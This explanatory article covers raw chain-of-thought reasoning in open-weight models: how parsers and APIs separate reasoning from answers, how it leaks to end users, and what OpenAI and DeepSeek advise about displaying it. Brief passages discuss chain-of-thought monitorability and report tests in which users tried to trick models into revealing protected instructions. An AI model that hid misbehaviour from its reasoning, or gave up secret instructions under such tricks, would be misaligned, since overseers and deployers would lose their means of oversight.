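# Raw reasoning in open-weight models and the advice not to show it to users

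## What is raw reasoning, and who can see it?

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers. The text of those steps, exactly as the model generated it, is called its raw reasoning or chain of thought. The raw reasoning behind one reply is a reasoning trace. People who use ChatGPT or a similar app rarely read a trace. They usually get a reasoning summary, a shorter account typically written by a second model.

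Developers disagree about whether users should see the raw text. OpenAI hides it in its own products. But in August 2025 it released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, two models that anyone can download, and whoever runs them can read all of their reasoning. OpenAI advised people who build applications on these models not to show that reasoning directly to users. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, told customers in its guide to the programming interface (API) of an earlier reasoning model that they could "view, display, and distill" the reasoning (to distill is to train one model on another's outputs).

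### One stream of text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again. The same loop produces both the reasoning and the answer. Training has made the model likely to write its reasoning first, then a marker, then the answer.

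Call the user's question $x$, the reasoning $r$ and the answer $a$. The probability of a complete reply is then

$$p(r, a \mid x) = \prod_{i} p(r_i \mid x, r_{<i}) \; \prod_{j} p(a_j \mid x, r, a_{<j})$$

where $r_{<i}$ stands for the reasoning tokens before the $i$-th, and $a_{<j}$ for the answer tokens before the $j$-th. The same function $p$, computed with the same weights (the numbers that training has set), appears in both products. The second product also contains $r$, because by the time the model starts on the answer its reasoning is part of the text it is continuing. That is how the reasoning can affect the answer.

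In *What Is Reasoning*, the programmer Ronacher (2026) writes that traces "really are just text". Software called a reasoning parser looks for markers in that text and uses them to separate the reasoning from the answer. In gpt-oss output, the markers include a channel, a label that identifies a message as reasoning, tool use or the final answer. But the separation depends on behavior the model has learned, and it can fail. Ronacher describes older models that, with their reasoning switched off, wrote their working into a command-line tool and discarded the output.

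DeepSeek's API guide gives a single length limit for the reasoning and the answer together, 32,000 tokens by default and 64,000 at most. A deployer of gpt-oss sets the amount of reasoning to low, medium or high effort with one sentence of ordinary text in the instructions at the top of the conversation.

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) includes an example of raw reasoning. A user tells gpt-oss-120b that details about it have leaked onto the internet, and asks how many "experts" (sub-networks, of which only a few are active at a time) each of its layers has. The model restates the request, writes that it needs to search, and calls a browsing tool. The first results don't help, so it makes 27 more calls, finds an article with the figure, and writes that it can now give the answer, which is 128. The raw reasoning is a running commentary with tool calls in between, and most of it does not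 appear in the final reply, which is two or three lines long.

Developers accept this extra text because it comes with much better results. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), OpenAI's announcement of its first reasoning model, o1, reported that o1 solved 74% of the problems on a hard American school mathematics exam with one attempt at each. GPT-4o, an earlier model that did not reason in this way, solved 12%. The two models also differed in training, so the gap does not isolate the effect of the written steps. But OpenAI also found that o1 itself scored higher the longer it reasoned.

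A reader who has every token of a trace may still not know why the model gave its answer, because the written steps may leave out or misreport something that mattered in the model's internal computation. Researchers use "faithfulness" to mean the extent to which the written reasoning reports what produced the answer. A related property, monitorability, is the extent to which a reader can detect misbehaviour from the reasoning. Both may suffer if a developer puts training pressure on the reasoning by rewarding or penalising the model for what its reasoning says and not only for its answer.

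### Developer, deployer and end user

The organisation that trained a model is its developer. A deployer runs the model, or builds an application on it, for other people. The people who use that application are its end users. OpenAI's documents call deployers "developers", which makes its advice about gpt-oss easy to misread. The advice is for companies and programmers who build on the model.

How much of the reasoning each party can see depends on where the model runs. A closed product is a model that people can use only through its developer's app or API. An open-weight model is one whose trained weights anyone can download and run. In *Open Language Models*, a guest lecture at Harvard, Lambert (2026) distinguishes open-weight models from fully open-source ones, whose developers also publish the training data and code, but people need only the weights to access the reasoning.

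| Where the model runs | Developer | Deployer | End user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed product, on the developer's servers | All of the reasoning | Whatever the developer returns: a summary, the full text or nothing | Whatever the developer or deployer displays |
| Open-weight model, on another company's servers | None of it | The host has all of it; a company building on the host gets what the host returns | Whatever the application displays |
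| Open-weight model, on the user's own machine | None of it | All of it | All of it (deployer and end user are one person) |

OpenAI ran o1 as a closed product and did not release its raw reasoning. ChatGPT users saw a summary. Deployers who used the API saw none of the reasoning, but OpenAI still billed them for the reasoning tokens. The programmer Willison called this frustrating in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*.

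A developer that offers a model only through its own apps and API can hide the reasoning, but does not have to. The Chinese company Moonshot AI made Kimi K3.1 Pro available on its apps and API on 23 October 2026 and released the weights on 4 November. For those twelve days the model was reachable only through Moonshot, just as o1 was reachable only through OpenAI. In *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Willison (2026) reports that the API returned a reasoning trace when he tried it on the first day. Hiding the reasoning also does not always work. Other researchers had already shown how to extract traces from closed models when Ronacher wrote his explanation.

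When an open-weight model runs on someone else's servers, the deployer is often two companies, one that hosts the model and sells access to it and another that builds the application. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI arranged support from many firms, including the cloud services Azure and AWS and smaller hosts such as Fireworks and Together AI. A host generates every token on its own machines, so it can return the reasoning or remove it. If the host removes it, the application builder can switch to another host or run the model itself, though running it may be expensive. For example, customers can use Amazon's open-weight model Ergo through Amazon's Bedrock service or download the weights and run it on their own hardware, according to Millward (2026) in *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity*.

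OpenAI does not see what gpt-oss writes on other companies' machines. The developer of an open-weight model sees the reasoning traces only if it also hosts the model, as DeepSeek does for customers of its own API.

Many open-weight models are small enough for one person to run. The smaller gpt-oss model needs 16 GB of memory, about what a good laptop has. Alibaba's Qwen4-35B-A3B, released in December 2026, works with Ollama, llama.cpp and other popular programs for running models at home (TechNode, *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context*, 2026). Someone who runs such a model alone is both its deployer and its end user. Advice to deployers about what to show end users serves no purpose here, because the person who would filter the reasoning already has it unfiltered. A chat program may put the reasoning behind a button to keep the screen tidy, but the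 user can still read it.

Anyone who runs an open-weight model for other people is a deployer, and those people are end users, who see what the deployer's application displays. For example, an employer might run gpt-oss on its own servers for its staff.

### Why releasing the weights gives the reasoning away

A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot keep the model's reasoning secret. To generate each token, the software has to feed the model everything written so far, including the reasoning, so the reasoning must be stored as readable tokens in the memory of the machine running the model. Whoever controls that machine can print it. OpenAI could withhold o1's reasoning because o1 ran on OpenAI's servers and only selected text left them, whereas gpt-oss runs on machines that OpenAI doesn't control.

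The developer could supply software that hides the reasoning by default, but the person running the model can change that software or use another program. The developer could train the model to write less reasoning, or reasoning fit for display, but that changes the text without hiding it. It could also put a rule in the licence. Some licences do regulate what an application displays, such as the one for Moonshot's Kimi K3, which requires very large services to show the model's name in their interface. Lambert says that such branding conditions have largely never stuck, and that many of the special conditions in model licences remain untested in court. And gpt-oss is released under Apache 2.0, a permissive licence that lets people use, change and sell the model.

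In its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), a document describing the models, their tests and their proper use, OpenAI acknowledged that it can neither add protections nor revoke access once the weights are released. Other parties will make their own decisions about how to keep their systems safe. OpenAI was thinking mainly of attackers who retrain a model to remove its refusals, but it also can't control whether developers display the model's reasoning. It can only advise them not to show it to users.

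### Releases from o1 to late 2026

OpenAI announced o1 on 12 September 2024. The company decided not to show users the model's raw reasoning after weighing user experience, competitive advantage and its wish to monitor the text, and it acknowledged that the decision had disadvantages.

DeepSeek-R1 followed in January 2025, with open weights and visible reasoning. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long after the first closed model with an equal benchmark score each open-weight model appeared. For R1 the gap is 130 days, and 130 days before its release on 20 January is the day o1 was announced. Developers could therefore keep reasoning of this quality to themselves for only four months. DeepSeek had also worked to make the reasoning easier to read. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains that a forerunner, R1-Zero, produced text that was hard to read and mixed languages,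 especially English and Chinese. For R1, DeepSeek collected thousands of examples of conversational thinking to train on, then trained the model further to keep its language consistent.

Alibaba released the Qwen3 family in April 2025, with models that could write reasoning first or answer directly. On 5 August, OpenAI released the gpt-oss models, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. OpenAI had not directly supervised their reasoning, and said it hoped others would use the models to study how to monitor reasoning. In November, the research institute Ai2 released Olmo 3, a reasoning model whose weights, data and code are all public.

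By Raschka's count, Kimi K3.1 Pro led all open-weight models on 3 December 2026, about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The leading American open-weight model was Ergo, about six months behind. Amazon released Ergo on 1 December and calls it an "agentic reasoning model" (Amazon, 2026). DeepSeek is also still publishing weights. Bhyllabus l'énigme's *Jumat AI & Machine Learning* (2026), a round-up on an Indonesian blog, lists an October update to DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash model. An outside tester found that the update used 20 to 30% fewer reasoning tokens, though some early users still thought it reasoned too much at its high setting.

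Few people will run the strongest of these models at home. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). That is about 24 times as many as gpt-oss-120b, which needs an 80 GB data-centre chip. Most end users will therefore use the largest open-weight models through a deployer, who decides what they see. People who run models on their own machines can read every token, but they will mostly be using smaller models.

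Some developers now divide their own models in a similar way. Alibaba kept its new flagship, Qwen4-Max, closed, but three weeks later it released the weights of Qwen4-35B-A3B. Stan (2026), in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*, points out that previous Qwen flagships had been open. With Qwen4-Max, Alibaba can again decide how much of the reasoning its customers get.

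## How do these models separate reasoning from the answer?

Reasoning parsers look for different markers in different model families. DeepSeek and Qwen models put their reasoning between think tags, whereas gpt-oss labels each message with a channel. If a marker is missing, or the software expects a different one, users may see the reasoning at the top of the answer.

### Think tags

A think tag looks like a tag in the source of a web page, with the word "think" inside it. The reasoning sits between an opening tag and a closing tag, and the answer follows the closing tag.

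The model does not always write both tags. Before it replies, software turns the conversation into one text with markers to show who wrote what, usually with a chat template, a small program that comes with the weights. The template can add the opening think tag at the end of the prompt, in which case the model's output begins with the reasoning and contains only the closing tag.

DeepSeek's prompts for its V4 models end in an opening tag when reasoning is on. When reasoning is off, they end in a closing tag, so the model goes straight to the answer. The prompts for the newer V4.1-Flash in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (2026) also end in an opening tag when reasoning is on. DeepSeek supplies Python scripts for V4 instead of a standard chat template. Deployers who use vLLM, a popular program for running models on servers, have to switch on a mode that applies the same format,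 according to vLLM's *DeepSeek V4 Pro*.

Qwen 3.8 output can also lack the opening tag. *Enhanced Qwen 3.8 Chat Templates for vLLM*, a community project, explains that the prompt supplies the tag and that deployers therefore need a parser that can handle output without it.

Some parsers treat everything as reasoning from the first token, while others wait for an opening tag. NVIDIA's *Reasoning Parsing (Dynamo)*, a guide to its software for serving models, lists which parsers do which. The parser for DeepSeek R1, V3.1 and V3.2 starts at the first token. The V4 parser is listed as waiting for a tag, although DeepSeek's V4 format puts that tag in the prompt. Dynamo may handle this elsewhere in its code, but a deployer would be wise to check a real reply before relying on the parser.

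Other families have their own markers. Magistral, a model from the French company Mistral, puts the word "THINK" in square brackets. IBM's Granite 3.2 introduces the two parts in ordinary English, with "Here's my thought process:" and "Here's my response:".

### The harmony format

OpenAI trained gpt-oss on a format called harmony, in which a reply can consist of several messages. Each message has a header that gives its author and, if the model wrote it, its channel. OpenAI describes the channels as showing who is meant to see a message:

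- **analysis** holds the raw reasoning. Calls to the built-in browser and Python tools usually go here too.
- **commentary** holds most calls to tools that the deployer has defined, such as a weather lookup. Sometimes the model also uses it for a preamble, a short message telling the user what it is about to do.
- **final** holds the answer.

The prompt for gpt-oss ends with the start of a new message from the model. As Ronacher points out, the model then picks the channel itself, so all the channel markers appear in the output.

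OpenAI's guide to the format shows a short reply as the list of numbers the model produces, one per token. Of the 36 tokens, 18 are for the reasoning, 8 for the answer and 10 for formatting. The special token 200005 marks the start of a channel, and the next token gives the channel's name, 35644 for "analysis" or 17196 for "final". These names are ordinary words that work as labels only because they follow the special token.

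gpt-oss does not work correctly without harmony, OpenAI warns. People who run it through Ollama, vLLM or a hosting company do not have to write the format themselves, because that software does it for them. They do depend on the software getting it right.

### One question, two routes

DeepSeek and vLLM both use "9.11 and 9.8, which is greater?" as a sample question in their guides. Suppose a model reasons "Write 9.8 as 9.80. Eighty hundredths is more than eleven." and then answers "9.8 is greater."

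An application sends the question to DeepSeek's API as a user message. DeepSeek's server builds the prompt, which ends in an opening think tag. The model generates the two sentences of reasoning, a closing think tag, the answer and a marker that ends the reply. A parser cuts the text at the closing tag and throws the markers away. According to DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode*, the application then receives two fields side by side:

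```
{
  "reasoning_content": "Write 9.8 as 9.80. Eighty hundredths is more than eleven.",
  "content": "9.8 is greater."
}
```

To show the user only the three-word answer, an application has to display `content` alone, because printing the whole message would also show the reasoning. If the application streams the reply, it receives many small pieces, each with text in one field or the other, and has to sort them as they arrive.

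DeepSeek's sample code specifies V4-Pro, but it has run a newer model since September. DeepSeek (2026) announced that from 14 September it would send all V4-Pro requests to V4.1 Flash until V4.1 Pro was ready.

With gpt-oss, the model writes a label for the analysis channel, then the two sentences, and ends the message. It then starts a new message with a label for the final channel and writes the answer. To find the end of the reasoning, vLLM's parser searches backwards from the newest token for the final channel's label. It then looks for the marker that starts the message text, allowing up to 20 tokens in between because the model sometimes puts other markers there. The search stops if it reaches the end of an earlier message, because otherwise the parser could treat the final answer from a previous turn as a sign that the current reasoning was over.

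The output an application receives depends on which of OpenAI's two interface designs the host has copied. The older one, Chat Completions, had no official place for raw reasoning, because OpenAI's own hosted models do not return it there. In *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* (2025), OpenAI asked hosts to follow OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models. The host puts the reasoning in a field called `reasoning`, beside `content`, and returns it unless the request excludes it.

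OpenAI extended the newer design, the Responses API, to make room for the text. A reply is now a list of items:

```
[
  {
    "type": "reasoning",
    "summary": [],
    "content": [{
      "type": "reasoning_text",
      "text": "Write 9.8 as 9.80. Eighty hundredths is more than eleven."
    }]
  },
  {
    "type": "message",
    "content": [{"type": "output_text", "text": "9.8 is greater."}]
  }
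]
```

The `summary` list is for a reasoning summary that users may read, and it is empty here because nobody has written one. The raw reasoning is next to it under `content`, the field name also used for the answer in the item below, so code that collects every `content` field will mix the two. For streamed responses, *Responses API streaming*, a guide on OpenAI's developer forum, lists separate events for raw reasoning, summaries and the answer. The raw reasoning and summary events both have "reasoning" in their names, so an application that displays every event with that word in its name will display the raw reasoning.

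Field names also differ between hosts. In August 2025, *Standardized Reasoning Content*, a Mozilla.ai blog post, compared four hosts. vLLM and xAI used `reasoning_content`, Ollama used `thinking` and Groq used `reasoning`. vLLM has since switched to `reasoning`, and its *Reasoning Outputs* warns that the old name may stop working. A deployer's filter that deletes only `reasoning_content` will let the renamed field through.

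### What to keep between turns

These interfaces generally have no memory, so the application resends the whole conversation with every request. It therefore has to handle the reasoning from earlier turns, and the rules for doing so differ by model.

For gpt-oss, the rule for keeping reasoning depends on whether the model has finished answering. Once it has written a message in the final channel, OpenAI wants developers to remove all earlier analysis messages from later prompts. Tool calls in the commentary channel can stay. But if the model's latest message is a tool call, it still needs the reasoning that led to the call, so the application keeps all analysis messages since the last final answer and sends them back with the tool's result.

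Some software has failed to remove old reasoning correctly. OpenAI's harmony library removes it only when the model's most recent message is a final answer. Some could therefore remain in longer conversations, so vLLM added a step that finds the last final answer and deletes every analysis message before it. The chat template that came with gpt-oss also always kept old reasoning that came before tool calls, according to a user called zhuexe. The user reported this in August 2025 in a discussion on OpenAI's model page on Hugging Face, the site where most developers publish weights.

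DeepSeek's current API has a different rule. In plain chat, applications may send old reasoning back, but the API ignores it. If the request includes tools, the application must return all earlier reasoning, even after the user has asked something new. If any is missing, the API rejects the request with a 400 error.

The guide gives an example of how this might help. A user asks for tomorrow's weather in Hangzhou, and the model looks up the date before it requests the forecast. When the user then asks about Guangzhou, the model already has the date and requests the forecast directly. This is weak evidence, because the date was also in the tool's output, which the application sends back anyway.

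Newer DeepSeek and Qwen models keep more of their earlier reasoning as a conversation continues. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) explains that V3.2 kept its reasoning from one tool call to the next but dropped it when the user sent a new message. V4 keeps it throughout a conversation that involves tools, partly because it can take in a million tokens at once. Qwen3 kept its reasoning during a series of tool calls and removed it afterwards, according to Hugging Face's *The 4 Things Qwen-3's Chat Template Teaches Us*. Qwen3.8 keeps the reasoning from all earlier messages unless the deployer turns this off (the setting is in *Qwen3.8 27B*, a guide from FriendliAI, which hosts the model).

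There is some evidence that keeping the reasoning text improves results. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), a report on a family of Chinese models, found that the model did consistently better when researchers kept its earlier reasoning than when they removed it, especially on long searches and software engineering. *DeepTool* (2026), which trains models to reason between tool calls, found an improvement on all seven of its benchmarks, including 3.2% on a set of mathematics problems. But both projects built their models to carry reasoning forward, so it is not surprising that removing it hurt performance. Neither result is a reason to ignore OpenAI's statement that gpt-oss needs old reasoning removed to perform at its best.

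Under these rules, an application may have to store raw reasoning that it never displays. If it stores the conversation in the user's browser, the user can read the reasoning there. Some programming libraries lose the reasoning. The standard OpenAI connector in LangChain, a popular toolkit for building applications, discards non-standard fields such as `reasoning_content`, and LangChain recommends a different connector for services like DeepSeek's. An application that uses the standard connector with DeepSeek and tools has no reasoning to send back, so it will probably get the 400 error.

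### How reasoning reaches users by accident

The simplest fault is a parser left off. In vLLM, the deployer must name a parser when starting the server, or the reasoning and the answer arrive together in `content`. LightLLM, a similar program, separates them by default but merges them if a request sets `separate_reasoning` to false (LightLLM's *Reasoning Parser*). For llama.cpp, which many people use to run models at home, *Qwen Fixed Chat Templates* recommends a setting that moves the reasoning to its own field. It warns that the reasoning can otherwise appear in the reply and stop tool calls halfway.

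When this fault occurs, the reply begins with the model's reasoning, followed by a closing think tag and the answer, and the reasoning field is empty or absent. The opening tag may be missing if the prompt supplied it. A web page may also treat the tag as formatting and not display it, so a test should examine the data from the server rather than the screen. The test can send the question about 9.11 and 9.8, check that the reasoning field contains text, and search `content` for either tag. It should be repeated with streaming on, and again with a tool available, because software often handles these cases separately. For example, vLLM has different code for streamed and complete replies from gpt-oss.

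A parser that is turned on can also fail because a tag is missing. If the opening tag was in the prompt but the parser looks for it in the output, all the reasoning goes into `content`. If the model never writes the closing tag, a parser that treats the output as reasoning from the first token will put the answer in the reasoning field too, and the user will see an empty reply. A parser that needs both tags may instead treat the whole text as the answer.

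In *qwen3.6-enhanced.jinja*, allanchan339 (May 2026) traced such a case in Qwen3.6. The model sometimes began a tool call without closing its reasoning first. The chat template found no closing tag, so it left `reasoning_content` empty. The raw text, with its unclosed opening tag, then went back into the conversation as part of the model's reply. On the next turn, the model appeared to be still reasoning when the tool call came. Reasoning leaked from one turn into the next, and some tool calls never ran. vLLM looks for tool calls only in `content`, so it misses any call that ends up in the reasoning. A tool call that doesn't run may therefore have the same cause as reasoning that appears in the answer.

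Cutting a reply off at its length limit has a similar effect. Many hosts, including Cerebras, a chip maker that also hosts models, count reasoning towards that limit. If the model reaches it while still reasoning, there is no closing tag. A deployer can reproduce this by setting a very low limit, asking a hard question and checking which field contains the unfinished text. The same test is worth running on gpt-oss. The *harmony parser* in vllm-mlx, for instance, recognises reasoning only if it finds the marker that ends the message. DeepSeek's own parser for V4 doesn't try to repair badly formed output, and DeepSeek tells deployers to add their own error handling.

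Sometimes the deployer has requested unseparated text without realising that it includes the reasoning. Cerebras offers three formats for gpt-oss: "parsed" puts the reasoning in its own field, "hidden" leaves it out, and "raw" joins it to the answer with nothing in between. Raw output looks like one continuous passage in which the model discusses the question and then suddenly addresses the user. It contains no tags, so searching for leftover ones will not catch the problem, and a filter has no reliable place to cut. The deployer can test for it by asking the same question in the parsed format and comparing the lengths of `content`, or more simply by checking whether the reasoning field exists.

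Preambles are meant for users, but they can be mistaken for reasoning because both appear before tool calls. In the Hugging Face discussion, zhuexe pointed out that the gpt-oss chat template treated any text before a tool call as reasoning, then told gpt-oss-120b to always explain its plan before using a tool and asked about the weather in Tokyo. The model wrote in the analysis channel that it had to explain its plan, then told the user in the commentary channel that it would look up the weather. When the template rebuilt this conversation for the next turn, it would have put the message to the user in the analysis channel. vLLM now puts text that accompanies a tool call in the commentary channel and only the `reasoning` field in the analysis channel.

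By itself, this mistake only hides a harmless message. But if a deployer notices that preambles are missing and displays the reasoning field to restore them, users will also see the real analysis. Displaying the entire commentary channel is not a good solution either, because it also contains the tool calls. A deployer can test for this by repeating zhuexe's experiment and checking that the plan appears where users can see it, that the analysis does not, and that both keep their places on the next turn.

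Stray markers are another warning sign. In a post on NVIDIA's developer forum, a user of its hosted gpt-oss-120b reported that the end-of-reply marker had appeared in the answer and the reasoning field was missing. LangChain users have also seen harmony markers in the output of gpt-oss agents. One of them, in *Harmony Response Format sometimes outputted when using gpt-oss-120b as an Agent*, blamed the model rather than the toolkit, but only suggested an experiment that might settle the question. A stray marker means that some formatting got past the parser, even if no reasoning leaked, so an automatic search for markers in `content` is worth running on every reply, not only before launch.

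### What hosts return by default

Most hosts return the reasoning automatically. W&B's guide *View reasoning information*, for example, says that its hosting service does this for gpt-oss-20b. Many of these guides are undated, so the table below sometimes gives the earliest date at which a guide could have described the models it covers.

| Host or software | Default | Field | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
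| OpenRouter's convention, which OpenAI recommends for gpt-oss | Returns reasoning separately | `reasoning` | August 2025 |
| W&B, gpt-oss-20b | Returns reasoning separately | `reasoning_content` | August 2025 or later |
| DeepSeek, V4 models | Reasoning on, returned separately | `reasoning_content` | Between April and August 2026 |
| Cerebras, Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3 Flash | Returns reasoning separately | `reasoning` | After the release of Qwen 3.8 |
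| vLLM | Separates it if the deployer names a parser | `reasoning` | After August 2025 |
| NVIDIA's Dynamo | Separates it if the deployer names a parser | `reasoning_content` | April 2026 or later |

The option to leave out the reasoning is not always available. On Cerebras, GLM 5.3 Flash has a hidden format but Kimi K3 does not, so an application that uses Kimi K3 there will receive the reasoning. Hiding the reasoning does not save money on tokens, because the model still generates it and Cerebras still counts it.

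A setup that works today can also stop working after an update. An older version of vLLM's guide told deployers to use two settings to separate reasoning and used the old name for the reasoning field. The current guide no longer mentions one of those settings. DeepSeek has also replaced a model while keeping its name. Deployers therefore need to repeat these tests whenever they change the model, the chat template, the serving software or the host, and from time to time even without a change.

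## What do developers tell deployers about showing it?

OpenAI advises deployers not to show users the raw reasoning of gpt-oss. The model card does not rule out showing filtered reasoning, but the developer guide recommends showing a summary instead. The gpt-oss licence does not require deployers to follow this advice, and nobody appears to enforce it. DeepSeek told customers in an earlier guide that they could display its model's reasoning. Its guide and model cards for V4 neither repeat this nor warn against showing the reasoning.

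### What OpenAI wrote

In section 4.4 of the gpt-oss model card, OpenAI tells developers not to show reasoning directly to users of their applications "without further filtering, moderation, or summarization". A deployer can therefore cut unsuitable passages, run the text through software that detects harmful content, or have another model summarise it. Users may still see long stretches of the reasoning verbatim with the first two methods.

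OpenAI's developer guide, *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*, goes further and tells deployers not to show raw reasoning to end users at all. For chat interfaces, it recommends reasoning summaries like those in ChatGPT, written by a model that also blocks harmful content.

In the README, the introductory page of the gpt-oss code repository, OpenAI lists full access to the reasoning as a feature that makes debugging easier and increases trust in the outputs, then adds that the reasoning is "not intended to be shown to end users". OpenAI gives no reason there and makes no exception for filtered text.

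A deployer who checks each trace for harmful content and displays the passing traces word for word follows the model card but not the guide. OpenAI dates both documents 5 August 2025, so the guide is not a later correction. To satisfy all three documents, a deployer should show a summary or nothing.

OpenAI makes the same distinction in its guide to the harmony format. It describes a preamble as a message that, "unlike the chain-of-thought, is intended to be shown to the end-user", in a passage zhuexe quoted in *Errors in chat template compared to spec*.

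The advice is only against showing traces to end users. A deployer's engineers can read them to debug an application, and the developer guide mentions analysis and safety research as uses for the raw text. If an employer runs gpt-oss for its staff, an accountant who asks it about expenses is an end user, but an engineer who reads the logs is not. The documents contain no exception for expert users, so the advice also covers a coding tool whose users are all programmers.

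OpenAI asks hosts to return raw reasoning by default, which is consistent with this advice because the recipient is normally a company building an application. That company then has to do the filtering, but it may never have read OpenAI's guide if it learned to use the model from the host's documentation. A host that runs its own public chat page is the deployer of that page and has to do the filtering itself.

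OpenAI itself published raw gpt-oss reasoning, in the announcement's example about experts per layer. This is compatible with the model card, since OpenAI could read the example before publishing it, whereas nobody can check reasoning in advance when an application streams it to users as the model writes it.

### The reasons OpenAI gives

OpenAI's reasons differ between the two longer documents:

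- **Hallucinated content** (model card)
- **Language that does not reflect OpenAI's safety policies** (model card)
- **Potentially harmful content** (developer guide)
- **Information the deployer did not mean to reveal**, such as its instructions to the model (developer guide)

The model card treats language outside the safety policies as a kind of hallucinated content, though a hallucination is normally a false statement that a model presents as fact. OpenAI uses the word in its normal sense in the next section of the card, which reports how the models answered about 4,000 factual questions without web access. gpt-oss-120b answered 78% of them incorrectly and gpt-oss-20b 91%, compared with 75% for o4-mini, one of OpenAI's closed models.

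These results make hallucination a weak reason for hiding the reasoning in particular. The answers can also contain many false statements, and OpenAI doesn't advise deployers to hide the answers. The reasoning could be worse, because it may include guesses that the model drops before it answers, but section 4.4 doesn't measure how often that happens.

A deployer can't assume that a gpt-oss model's reasoning will follow OpenAI's content policies, even if its answers do. OpenAI trained the two gpt-oss models to refuse many kinds of harmful request, and when it tested their output for content that its policies forbid, both generally did about as well as o4-mini. But OpenAI put no direct training pressure on the reasoning.

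Even so, OpenAI's policies may not suit every application. A company that makes homework software for children will probably want a stricter filter, while one that helps moderators classify violent threats may need to allow language that a general filter would block. The developer guide's reason, that the content may be harmful, is easier to adapt because deployers can consider what would harm their own users.

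The last reason is more about protecting the deployer than the user. Suppose a shop instructs gpt-oss to offer unhappy customers a 10% discount, and to go up to 20% if they threaten to leave. The model may repeat that rule in its reasoning. Even if the reply mentions only the 10%, a customer who can read the reasoning will learn that threatening to leave could get them 20%.

Nothing in that trace is offensive or dangerous, so a filter for hate, violence or illegal advice would let it through. A deployer could do what the model card asks and still reveal its own instructions. The summary that the guide recommends might also reveal them. OpenAI describes the summarising model as blocking harmful content but doesn't mention removing a deployer's instructions, so the deployer should ask for that explicitly.

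Deployers can't depend on telling the model to keep its instructions secret instead. The model card reports tests of how well the models obey higher-priority instructions when a user tries to get around them, including some in which the user tried to trick the model into revealing a password it had been told to protect. The gpt-oss models generally did worse than o4-mini on these tests. OpenAI said more research was needed to explain why, and noted that deployers can train the models further to resist such tricks.

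### DeepSeek's permission to display and distill

DeepSeek's guide to deepseek-reasoner, the API name for its earlier reasoning model, said the API gave "users" access to the model's reasoning so they could "view, display, and distill" it. The guide is for programmers, so "users" here means API customers, whom OpenAI would call developers. It doesn't warn them about what the reasoning might contain.

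*Thinking Mode*, DeepSeek's guide for V4, doesn't include the phrase. It explains how to receive the reasoning and when to send it back. A sample program prints the reasoning alongside the answer and any tool calls so the programmer can follow each step. DeepSeek doesn't say whether an application may show the reasoning to its users or whether customers may train other models on it.

DeepSeek's contract still lets customers train on the raw reasoning. The *DeepSeek Open Platform Terms of Service* (DeepSeek, 2025) assigns any rights DeepSeek has in the outputs to the customer. It lets customers use outputs for a wide range of purposes, including developing products and training other models, such as by distillation. The terms are dated 20 January 2025, the day DeepSeek released R1 and announced that customers could now use API outputs for fine-tuning (further training of an existing model)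 and distillation (DeepSeek, 2025). DeepSeek had not withdrawn the terms when it released V4 in April 2026, since the V4 model card (DeepSeek, 2026) refers API customers to them.

Reasoning is very likely an output under the terms, though they don't mention it by name. They define outputs as the content the model produces in response to an input, including text, tables and code. The deepseek-reasoner guide also listed the reasoning field under "Output" and counted the reasoning towards the maximum output length.

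Displaying the reasoning is not on the list of permitted uses either, but the list is open-ended, and the customer receives whatever rights DeepSeek had. A deployer can reasonably conclude that it may still display it, although DeepSeek no longer says so as plainly as in the old guide.

DeepSeek's terms also describe its service as neutral, basic technology and hold customers responsible for the applications they build with it. Customers must guarantee that the outputs will not break the law and have measures to prevent misuse, such as monitoring and emergency procedures. If a customer violates the terms, DeepSeek can suspend or close its account without notice and claim compensation for losses. DeepSeek's broad permission to use outputs would not excuse a deployer that showed users illegal material from a trace.

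DeepSeek's permission and OpenAI's warning are therefore less contradictory than they look, because DeepSeek was telling customers what they were allowed to do with the reasoning, while OpenAI is advising deployers on what they should do. Neither DeepSeek's guides nor its terms promise that the reasoning is suitable for the public.

### Warnings, permissions and silence

The table compares what the two companies' documents contain about showing reasoning to end users.

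| Document | Date | Position on display |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, gpt-oss model card | August 2025 | Warns against showing it directly; allows filtering, moderation or a summary |
| OpenAI, developer guide | August 2025 | Warns against showing it; recommends a summary |
| OpenAI, gpt-oss README | August 2025 or later | Describes it as not intended for end users |
| DeepSeek, guide to deepseek-reasoner | January 2025 or later | Permits display |
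| DeepSeek, platform terms | January 2025 | Permit wide use of outputs; do not mention display |
| DeepSeek, V4 model card | April 2026 | Silent |
| DeepSeek, V4 card on Hugging Face | April 2026 or later | Silent |
| DeepSeek, *Thinking Mode* | Between April and August 2026 | Silent |

DeepSeek published two model cards for V4. One is a short technical document about the model's design, licences, intended uses and training data. The other, on Hugging Face, is mostly benchmark results and instructions for running the model. Both describe the reasoning modes, but neither says who should see the reasoning.

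The Hugging Face card could mislead a deployer looking for a safe text to display. In a table of response formats, DeepSeek labels the text between the think tags "thinking" and the text after them "summary". Here "summary" means the model's answer, not a reasoning summary of the kind OpenAI recommends. A deployer who wants a reasoning summary from V4 will have to produce it separately.

DeepSeek doesn't address the question in these cards. It may have left the decision to deployers, or not considered it. Deployers' permission to display V4's reasoning comes from the licence and the platform terms, not from this omission, and they would have it even if the cards contained a warning like OpenAI's.

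The silence is also not evidence that the reasoning is safe. Some of OpenAI's reasons depend on how a developer trained its model, so they may apply more or less strongly to V4 than to gpt-oss. But any model that writes out its reasoning can repeat its instructions there. If the shop in the example switched from gpt-oss to V4, it would no longer have a developer's warning about this, but customers could still find the 20% discount in the reasoning.

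### Is the advice binding?

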